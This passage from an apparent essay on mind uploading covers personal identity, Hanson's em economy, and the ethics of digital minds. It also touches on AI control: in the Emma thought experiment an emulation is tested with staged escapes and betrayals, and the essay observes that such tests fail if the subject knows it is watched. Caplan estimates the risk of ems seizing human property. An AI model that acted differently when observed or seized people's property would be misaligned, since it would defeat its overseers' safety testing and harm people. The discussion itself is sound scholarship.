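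Chalmers points out that even if uploads are conscious, they may not be the people they copy. A person and their molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same kind of experiences. But if someone killed one of them, the other's survival might be some consolation, but the victim would still be dead.

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman called Maria on Monday, and on Tuesday they start two emulations from the same file. One wakes in a simulated flat and the other in a simulated cabin, and both remember lying down in the scanner. The scan might be harmless, in which case Maria goes home, or it might kill her, as every known method of imaging synapses would. The main theories of personal identity give different answers about where she is on Tuesday.

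| Theory | Maria goes home, two copies wake | Maria dies, two copies wake | Maria dies, one copy wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: a person lasts as long as their brain or body | She is the woman who goes home | She is dead | She is dead |
| Psychological, with no branching allowed | Nobody is Maria | Nobody is Maria | She is the copy |
| Closest continuer: a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them | She is the woman who goes home | A tie, so probably nobody | She is the copy |
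| Branching: a person can have several continuations | All three continue her life | Both copies continue her life | The copy continues her life |

Psychological theories say that a person survives if a later person has their memories and character as a result of the earlier person's mental states. Both copies meet this condition. But if the copies in the flat and the cabin are both Maria, they must be the same person as each other. They aren't, because one may be bored while the other is frightened. Some psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if there is no branching. Applied strictly, this rule means that Maria stops existing when the copies wake, even if the scan was harmless and the woman who was scanned is still living at home.

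The closest-continuer theory avoids that result, but it makes Maria's survival depend on events elsewhere. If she has died and only the copy in the flat is running, she has survived as that copy. If somebody then starts the copy in the cabin, she may not have survived, even though nothing in the flat has changed.

On the branching view, all the continuations of a person have equal status. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano takes this position, calling an upload "a new and equally valid version of that person" (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *Michael Graziano on mind uploading*, 2019). Supporters disagree about whether deleting a copy would be acceptable. Some think that each branch becomes a separate person at once, so deleting either copy would be a death. Others think that a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a recent copy might be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

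In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy of it. A person, say Maria, could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. He points out that the leading theories of identity treat minds as particular things, and he concludes that Chalmers's defence of uploading, which does the same, is unsound. But the view that Maria is an abstract object has consequences that are hard to accept. She could be in a flat and a cabin at once, and both bored and frightened. If an accident destroyed one copy, it would be hard to say what had died.

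### Parfit and what matters in survival

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons separating the two halves of a brain and putting each into its own body, where each keeps many of the original person's characteristics. The original can't be identical to both. But Parfit thought the original would be psychologically connected to each, and that this connection, rather than identity, is what matters when we care about surviving. If he was right, Maria has no reason to dread the second copy. If one copy waking would be as good for her as ordinary survival, two copies waking can't be as bad as death.

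Parfit's view is hardest to accept when the scan leaves the original person unharmed. If Maria goes home and learns on Wednesday that she has a week to live, her copies still have nearly everything Parfit says matters, so on his view she should find this much less frightening than an ordinary death. Many people in her position would be terrified anyway. Parfit could say the terror is a mistake, while people who hold a biological view will say it is justified.

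Chalmers constructs an argument against uploading from the harmless scan. When Maria goes home after the scan, neither copy is Maria. It is hard to see how killing her instead could turn one of them into her, so destructive uploading would be a form of death. A closest-continuer theorist can answer that her death could make this difference, because it removes a rival. Chalmers thinks it is better to treat the harmless scan as a case of branching, in which Maria survives as the original and both copies, even if she isn't strictly identical to any of them. He admits that this raises uncomfortable questions about which of them would own her house.

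Professional philosophers are divided on a similar question, whether a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. The split was 67% to 22% among those with a psychological view of identity and 12% to 70% among those with a biological view. A later survey found 35.2% for survival and 40.1% for death. Anyone who thinks a person survives uploading must also accept that the duplicate can be software.

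### Gradual and sudden uploading

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive gradual uploading. Suppose that technicians replace 1% of a man's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. After one month he is surely the same man, and the same seems true of each month compared with the one before. If each stage is the same person as the next, the last must be the same person as the first. Anyone who denies this has to say that one particular replacement killed him. But the technicians could replace one neuron at a time, so replacing a single neuron might kill him, and then the ordinary death of neurons might be killing all of us without our knowledge.

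This reasoning resembles the argument about the heap of sand. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees, so that the man survives almost entirely from one month to the next but hardly at all over the whole period. Chalmers replies that our bodies also replace the matter in our brains over the years, and few people think this slowly kills them. He puts most weight on continuity. If the man stays awake throughout, an unbroken stream of consciousness runs from the living brain to the finished upload, which Chalmers takes as very strong evidence that the same person has survived.

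Chalmers then speeds the process up. If the man survives a replacement spread over 100 months, he should also survive one that takes a few hours, minutes or seconds. Instant replacement is the limit of this series, so perhaps he survives that as well. Pessimists can object that the person survives gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, in which each state of the brain directly produces the next. In a sudden replacement, a stored file comes between the old brain and the new computer. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimists' best reply. His instincts favour optimism, but he would hesitate before accepting a destructive scan, though he would be happy to upload gradually.

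Gradual uploading still faces the problem of copies. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if somebody kept the old planks of Theseus's ship as they were replaced and built a second ship from them. Technicians might likewise preserve the man's old neurons and reassemble them. Even if they threw the neurons away, the man would now be software, and anyone with access to the file could start a second copy. He may survive the slow transition, but he could be in Maria's position the next day.

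Replacing the brain's cells gradually is the uploading method furthest from what engineers can do now. It would need billions of devices that work inside a living brain and each learn the behaviour of one cell. Researchers are instead developing destructive scanning, which Chalmers is unsure he would survive.

### Missing memories and altered character

Chalmers uses "partial upload" for a person whose brain contains both neurons and devices. His argument doesn't cover models that copy only part of a person, such as digital twins made from interviews. These twins reproduce some of a person's answers but not the process that led to them, so he gives no reason to think that they are conscious. The model of the mouse's visual cortex fails Kanai and Ma's condition because its neurons don't influence one another. If Seth or Tononi is right, even a full emulation on an ordinary computer would experience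 little or nothing, and so would a partial one.

An emulation that works well but lacks some of the person's memories raises the question of identity more sharply. Suppose Maria has died and her only copy lacks her memories of the last ten years. On a biological view, she is dead however good the copy is. On a psychological view, she may well have survived, because people who lose years of memory after an accident are still the same people. Parfit's relation comes in degrees, so the copy would keep much of what matters, and a copy with only her childhood memories would keep less. The closest-continuer theory needs a minimum standard, because otherwise a crude chatbot could count as Maria if nothing closer to her existed.

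A copy could also keep Maria's memories but lose her character, which may be the more likely failure. In a survey of people who work on brain preservation, 17 of the 21 who chose a standard answer agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, not in finer molecular detail. If they are right, a scan of the wiring might capture much of what Maria remembered. Her temperament and way of learning may depend more on chemistry that the scan misses. The copy could then recall her wedding perfectly without any of the feelings she would have had about it. Under theories that base personal identity on memory, the copy would still be Maria, though her husband might not accept it as her.

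Chalmers thinks that a superintelligent AI might someday reconstruct a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's recollections. If the result worked like the original brain, he would treat it much like a delayed upload. Current models built from such records are nowhere near that, and they fill gaps with what a typical person might have said. A psychological theorist would not count an invented memory as Maria's, even if it happened to be correct, because nothing that happened to her caused it.

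### What brain-preservation practitioners think

In the survey that covered memory, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) also asked whether emulation would bring anyone back. The respondents preserve human brains or bodies in the hope of reviving them later, or research, manage or fund that work. The researchers asked them to imagine an emulation meant to revive them, done as well as possible and on brain-like hardware if necessary.

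| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

Nearly three-quarters at least leaned towards yes. But the researchers invited only 46 people, drawn from speakers at a biostasis conference and their own professional networks, and 22 replied, so one person's answer could change a result by about 5 percentage points. People who think revival is impossible rarely choose a career in biostasis, and some of the researchers run or work for companies and non-profits that preserve bodies or brains. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge both the selection bias and the financial incentives. They also mention a survey of people interested in cryonics, in which only about half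 felt that an emulated version would be them in the ways that matter.

The answers are also hard to interpret because "revival" and "continuity of experience" combine the question of consciousness with the question of identity. Someone who expected a conscious copy that wasn't the original person would probably have answered no, and so would someone who expected no consciousness at all.

Asking the uploads themselves wouldn't help much, because their answers would reflect what the person believed before the scan. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be distressed to find out what it was running on. If two copies were made of someone who believed she would survive the scan, both would say that she had.

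## Societies of digital people: forecasts and ethics

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) asks how uploads would live and work, whereas most discussions concern whether they would be conscious and whether they would be the people they copy. Hanson calls them "ems", short for emulations. He assumes that engineers can make ems cheaply, copy them exactly and run them at different speeds, but can't usefully redesign them, because brains are still too complex to understand. He also assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive, so employers are eager to use them.

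### How copying would drive down wages

The central argument goes back to a 1994 essay in which Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. An investor offers to lend the money for a copy. The copy would have the lawyer's skills but not her spouse, possessions or job, and it would owe the price of the computer it runs on. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

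The same reasoning applies to each further copy. The copies compete for the same clients, so fees fall, and the copying stops only when another copy would earn less than the lawyer's minimum. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but even a few who agree can supply the whole market if nobody stops them.

Hanson later gave Gizmodo a more exact version. Once factories can make plenty of computers for ems, the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. As an hourly wage, this is

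w = h + T/(nH) + p

Here h is the hourly cost of running an em, T the cost of training one, n the number of copies, H the hours each copy works over its career, and p the extra payment. Suppose a human lawyer charges $200 an hour, h is $5, T is $10 million, H is 10,000 and p is $1.

| Copies | Training cost per hour of work | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,006 |
| 100 | $10 | $16 |
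| 10,000 | $0.10 | $6.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.001 | about $6 |

One trained em (an emulated human mind) can't compete with a human lawyer, but six copies are enough to undercut her, and the wage then falls until it barely covers the cost of the computer. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time technicians have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

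The prices in this example are far below today's. The lowest estimate for current chips was $4,000 per hour of work, for an emulation fitted onto 10,000 chips and running at five times human speed. That price would have to fall 20-fold before an em could compete with a lawyer who charges $200 per hour, and 800-fold to reach $5 per hour.

Ems on such wages would be poor, but Hanson points out that they need not suffer hunger, illness or grime, and that virtual luxuries cost very little. He expects ordinary humans to lose their wages and live on their investments, because they would own the capital from which the new economy grew. He estimates that this economy would double every month or so. An investment of $1,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $4 million in a year.

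People without investments would get nothing from this. A commenter at Econlib (2011) made this objection to a similar forecast about robots, adding that the transition might be politically difficult. In 1994, Hanson argued that governments should tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to the people who lose out, instead of banning copying. He thought a ban would only delay the change and make it more sudden, since computers would be cheaper by the time somebody broke the ban.

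### A thousand times faster

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. He expects the typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed, experiencing a year in under nine hours. To such an em, the physical world would seem almost frozen. Even signals moving at the speed of light would cause noticeable delays, so two ems would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk normally in virtual reality. Hanson therefore expects them to crowd into a few dense, hot cities full of computers and cooling pipes.

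He thinks ems would become mentally inflexible after a few centuries of experience, which would take a few months at this speed. They could then retire cheaply by slowing down. At a thousandth of human speed, the em in the example would cost half a cent an hour to run, but it would experience only about two weeks in 40 calendar years.

Ems would do most of their work through short-lived copies, which Hanson calls spurs. An em might make a spur at the start of the working day for a single task, then delete or retire it afterward. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the original learns nothing from the work. Hanson expects most ems to see the end of a spur as forgetting part of their day rather than as a death.

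Hanson also expects employers to copy only the best workers. All the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a clan might have billions or trillions of members. Hanson predicts that the copies would tend to be smart, hard-working, married and religious, because such people are more productive today.

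The wage argument doesn't depend on how fast ems run, but much of the rest does. If ems stayed near the limit for current chips, about five times human speed, they could talk and work alongside humans, and the two societies would change at more similar rates.

### Objections to Hanson's forecast

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepts the wage argument for minds that can be copied, but he rejected much of the rest of the book in a review for Econlib (2016).

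Caplan's most damaging objection is that Hanson predicts em society mostly by analogy with people, yet investors would copy only a tiny, unusual sample of them. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson came close to conceding this in 1994, when he wrote that lenders would look for capable people with the most "extreme and pliable values". If investors do choose such people, predictions based on how typical people behave are unreliable.

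Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether employers would hurt ems to make them work. Hanson argues that they rarely would, because employers in advanced industries rarely hurt workers now. Caplan replies that workers today can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists were motivated by fear of execution if they failed. Caplan seems right that Hanson's evidence applies only to workers who are free to leave, so the treatment of ems would depend heavily on their legal rights.

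Hanson bases his growth estimate partly on 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Caplan lists factors this estimate leaves out, including planning rules, scarce natural resources and any crucial task that ems do badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. The printer figures are better read as the shortest doubling time that machinery might allow for the economy than as a forecast.

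Hanson expects ems to leave human property alone, because they would depend on the same courts and financial institutions that protect it. He compares humans to today's pensioners, whom workers could rob but don't. Caplan answers that even a small risk would add up quickly. Fast ems might go through about 100 generations in one human year, so if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. He admits that docile ems would pose no serious threat, so his first objection weakens this one. In 1994, Hanson advised letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, since segregated groups are more likely to rebel.

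### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, goes further than Hanson by asking what happens if copies are willing to die for one another. He uses the term "superorganism", by analogy with colonies of social insects, for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save an emulation's state regularly and find the state in which it worked best, perhaps well rested and free of distractions. For each short task, the group could start a copy from that state, let it work for an hour or less, and delete it. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

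Suppose this doubled the work done per hour of computing in the lawyer example. A superorganism could charge $3 for work that used to cost $6. Ordinary ems who matched that price would earn $3 an hour, less than the $5 they need to keep running. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. A country could forbid them, but it would have to compete with countries that allowed them.

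Some people might volunteer to be copied even if the copies would soon be deleted. Those who share Parfit's view of survival might regard the loss of an hour-old copy as no worse than a night they can't remember, and a soldier willing to die for a cause might also be willing to have a hundred million copies die for it.

Regular deletion would also limit value drift for anyone who wanted uploads for AI safety. An upload's values might change over time, but a fresh copy from a tested state would always start with the same loyalties. Shulman suggests that two rival states could use such copies to inspect each other's compliance with a treaty, then erase the inspectors' memories so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. Such copies could also staff a police force with one officer for every citizen, which he thinks could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent dictatorship.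 A superorganism might start a war that killed 90% of its members, since it could replace them afterwards.

### Which forecasts need copies of brains?

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky draws on Hanson's book but finds it too specific, and he doubts that a real society of digital people would have much in common with the one Hanson describes. He bases his own conclusions on the ability to copy a mind and control everything it experiences.

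Copying would allow much better experiments on human life. Someone unsure whether meditation was worth the effort could have a copy try it for several years and report back. Control of the virtual environment could abolish disease and violence, since the software could, for example, stop a punch from landing. But a ruler who controlled the software could also trap people by programming the world to return to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power. Karnofsky calls this lock-in and notes that a good society could use it to make basic rights permanent.

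Karnofsky argues in the *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes that most of this would hold for digital people who were not copies of anyone, and that unconscious copies would have much the same economic effects. He had already argued in *The Duplicator* that a machine for copying people could cause explosive economic growth.

| Forecast | Does it need copies of brains? |
|---|---|
| Wages fall towards the cost of computing | No. Any software that does the same work and copies cheaply would have this effect |
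| Clans of a few elite humans fill most jobs, and ems marry and retire | Yes. The forecast relies on ems behaving like people |
| Workers accept deletion after an hour | No. Developers might train other AI to accept it more easily |
| Rulers make a society permanent | No. It applies to any minds living in a virtual world |
| Copies outvote humans or exhaust public benefits | No, but the case for giving software votes and benefits is clearest for copies of people |

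AI progress has undermined Hanson's assumption that ems would arrive while other AI was still far from human ability. AI models do a good deal of skilled work for a tiny fraction of what an em would cost, so the wage argument may apply to AI long before there are any ems. If ems came later, they would have to compete with AI on price for most of the work they could do, and they might not earn enough to cover their running costs. In that case, Hanson's society could form only if somebody paid to run it for other reasons.

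### Sharing votes and income

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what humans would owe to digital minds with moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. They call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a super-beneficiary. An ordinary upload might qualify because it needs little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten uploads for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. AI designed from scratch might get even more well-being from the same resources, by feeling pleasures far more intense than a human brain can produce.

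Equal treatment could then ruin humans. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each resident a basic income of $1,000 a month, and its digital residents make a billion copies of themselves. The same budget, divided equally, would give each resident $9.90 a month, which might keep a cheap upload running but wouldn't feed a person. If the copies could vote, they would also have 99% of the votes.

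Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, humans' 0.01% would be worth 100 times everything humanity owns today. The main difficulty is making the arrangement last once humans are a small minority who think more slowly than digital minds.

They propose testing any such rule by asking whether it would be fair to humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money first. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their duplicates. Similar rules for uploads would therefore not be mere prejudice, but it would be prejudice to treat uploads worse simply because they run on computers, since uploads' minds are so similar to human minds.

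*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument conflates the claims of groups with those of individuals. A billion ordinary uploads have a strong claim as a group, but none of them has a stronger claim than any one human. This distinction matters to people who think ethics should compare individuals' claims one at a time, without adding them up.

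### Suffering in emulated animals

Researchers will almost certainly emulate animals before people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of such emulations uncertain and proposes that researchers who don't know whether an emulated animal can suffer treat it as if it had the same capacities as the real animal. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him as saying that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated one's.

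Laboratories could spare animals by testing painkillers on emulations instead. But emulations would make painful experiments much easier to repeat. If a laboratory replaced 100 mice with one emulation and ran the test 10,000 times, it would cause far more suffering than before, provided the emulation can suffer. Experimenters could try switching off the emulation's pain pathways, but this would ruin a study of pain and might alter other behaviour.

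Existing rules on animal experiments don't cover emulated animals. The European Union's 2010 directive on animals in research protects live vertebrates, including larvae that can feed themselves, and live cephalopods such as octopuses. A laboratory would need permission to kill a mouse for scanning, but not to run the resulting emulation.

Developing brain emulations would require experiments on living animals, including the recordings and tests that modellers need to check their work. An emulation project would therefore cause some animal suffering even if its emulations felt nothing.

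### Emma

The fullest account of what could go wrong with a human emulation is a thought experiment. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and monkeys, and wants to emulate a human. Thousands of volunteers have let it scan their brains. OpenMind builds a single emulation, Emma, with many of her settings averaged across all the volunteers. Her development has four stages:

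1. The averaged brain barely works. Engineers adjust it by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity.
2. Emma's thinking comes to resemble dreaming or psychosis. She probably has sensations and emotions, but they are disjointed. This lasts for about another million years.
3. She becomes coherent, and safety testing begins. Engineers make her believe that she has escaped, or that someone has betrayed her, and watch what she does. When she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. This takes about 10 million years of her time, but less than two years on the calendar.
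4. OpenMind tests groups of her copies for another 10 billion years of their time, then sells her, with special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma in ten ways: by creating her as it does, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They argue that making a real emulation safe would probably involve many of these wrongs, though they don't predict it would involve all ten. They conclude that nobody should create an emulation until people have found a better way.

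OpenMind could answer that Emma would not exist without the testing, and that the company could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad reply that paying someone more doesn't excuse punching them, and that pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that engineers deleted. OpenMind could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. But if every company reasoned this way, their fears would create the race they cited as a justification.

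The example is extreme partly because of the averaging. A copy of one healthy person would start with a working brain and might need far less repair. It would also remember agreeing to the project, whereas Emma is not a copy of any one person and could not have agreed to anything. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma's consent could ever count, because OpenMind would have shaped the mind that gave it. This objection is weaker for an upload of an informed volunteer, who agreed before anyone altered them.

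Deception is harder to avoid. Researchers could check whether an upload was trustworthy enough for safety work by staging temptations for it, but they would learn very little if the upload knew it was being tested. A volunteer could agree in advance to some deception, as people sometimes do in psychology experiments, but not to each particular lie.

### Consent, ownership and deletion

Even a careful team's first emulation might be someone who is confused, in pain or unable to speak, and the engineers would need to run it to find the fault. According to Inverse, Sandberg told a conference, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." The Carboncopies Foundation lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues in developing a working one.

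Engineers could pause a damaged emulation and store it until they knew how to repair it. At 2023 prices, the hard disks to store an emulation that can learn would cost less than $60,000, which is less than running it for an hour would cost. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete the first few failed emulations, though it would matter to a superorganism that made thousands of copies a day. Bradley and Saad object that backups only postpone the problem, because somebody must eventually decide whether to restart them, and restarting one creates another person whom the company could mistreat.

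A volunteer for a destructive scan can consent to their own death and to the first tests, but the copy has to live with the results and might change its mind. Hanson suggested that many early uploads might be people whom cryonics companies had frozen after death, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. These people couldn't consent or object to the particular project before the scan.

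An upload would depend completely on whoever owned its computer. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of your mind running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have your interests at heart. They say this should worry people more if they think the upload would really be them. Hanson expects most uploads to fear theft, since someone who stole one copy could make millions of slaves from it. He thought uploads might want skulls that destroy themselves if anyone opens them.

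Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the lawyer example, a slave would save its owner only the $1 an hour that a free em earns above its running costs. But an owner with a million slaves would still save $1 million an hour, and some people would want victims for reasons other than money.

Karnofsky's FAQ describes rules that might prevent the worst of this. Each new digital person, including every copy, would have full legal rights and a prepaid contract for enough computing to live a normal lifespan. The server's owner couldn't alter a digital person's surroundings without that person's consent, and would have to switch off anyone who asked to stop existing. The contracts would also slow the fall in wages, because nobody could make a copy for an hour's work and then delete it. That restriction would give companies a strong incentive to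 move their servers to countries without these rules.

### Legal personhood

Some people oppose giving software any legal personhood. Pope Leo XIV argued in October 2026 that granting it to AI risks obscuring human responsibility.

Uploads can make it hard to assign legal responsibility. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 copies of a trader and they rig a market. If the law treats the copies as responsible adults, the bank might blame them, although they own almost nothing and the bank can replace them from a saved file. It also isn't clear which copies a court should punish. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does, and let them buy insurance against one another's actions.

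Personhood doesn't have to free the bank from liability, however. Human employees are legal persons, and courts still make employers pay for much of the harm that employees do at work. Lawmakers could also protect uploads from cruelty without giving them the right to vote or make contracts, as they do with animals. The Pope was speaking about AI systems in general, and his argument is most persuasive for software that probably feels nothing. It is much less persuasive for a copy of a human being who remembers a childhood and asks not to be deleted, because denying that copy any rights would leave its owner free to do almost anything to it.

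The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that bar AI from being a legal person. The laws don't mention brain emulation, so a court would have to decide whether a copied human mind counts as artificial intelligence. If the court said yes, an upload in those states probably could not own its wages, sign a contract or sue the company that runs it.
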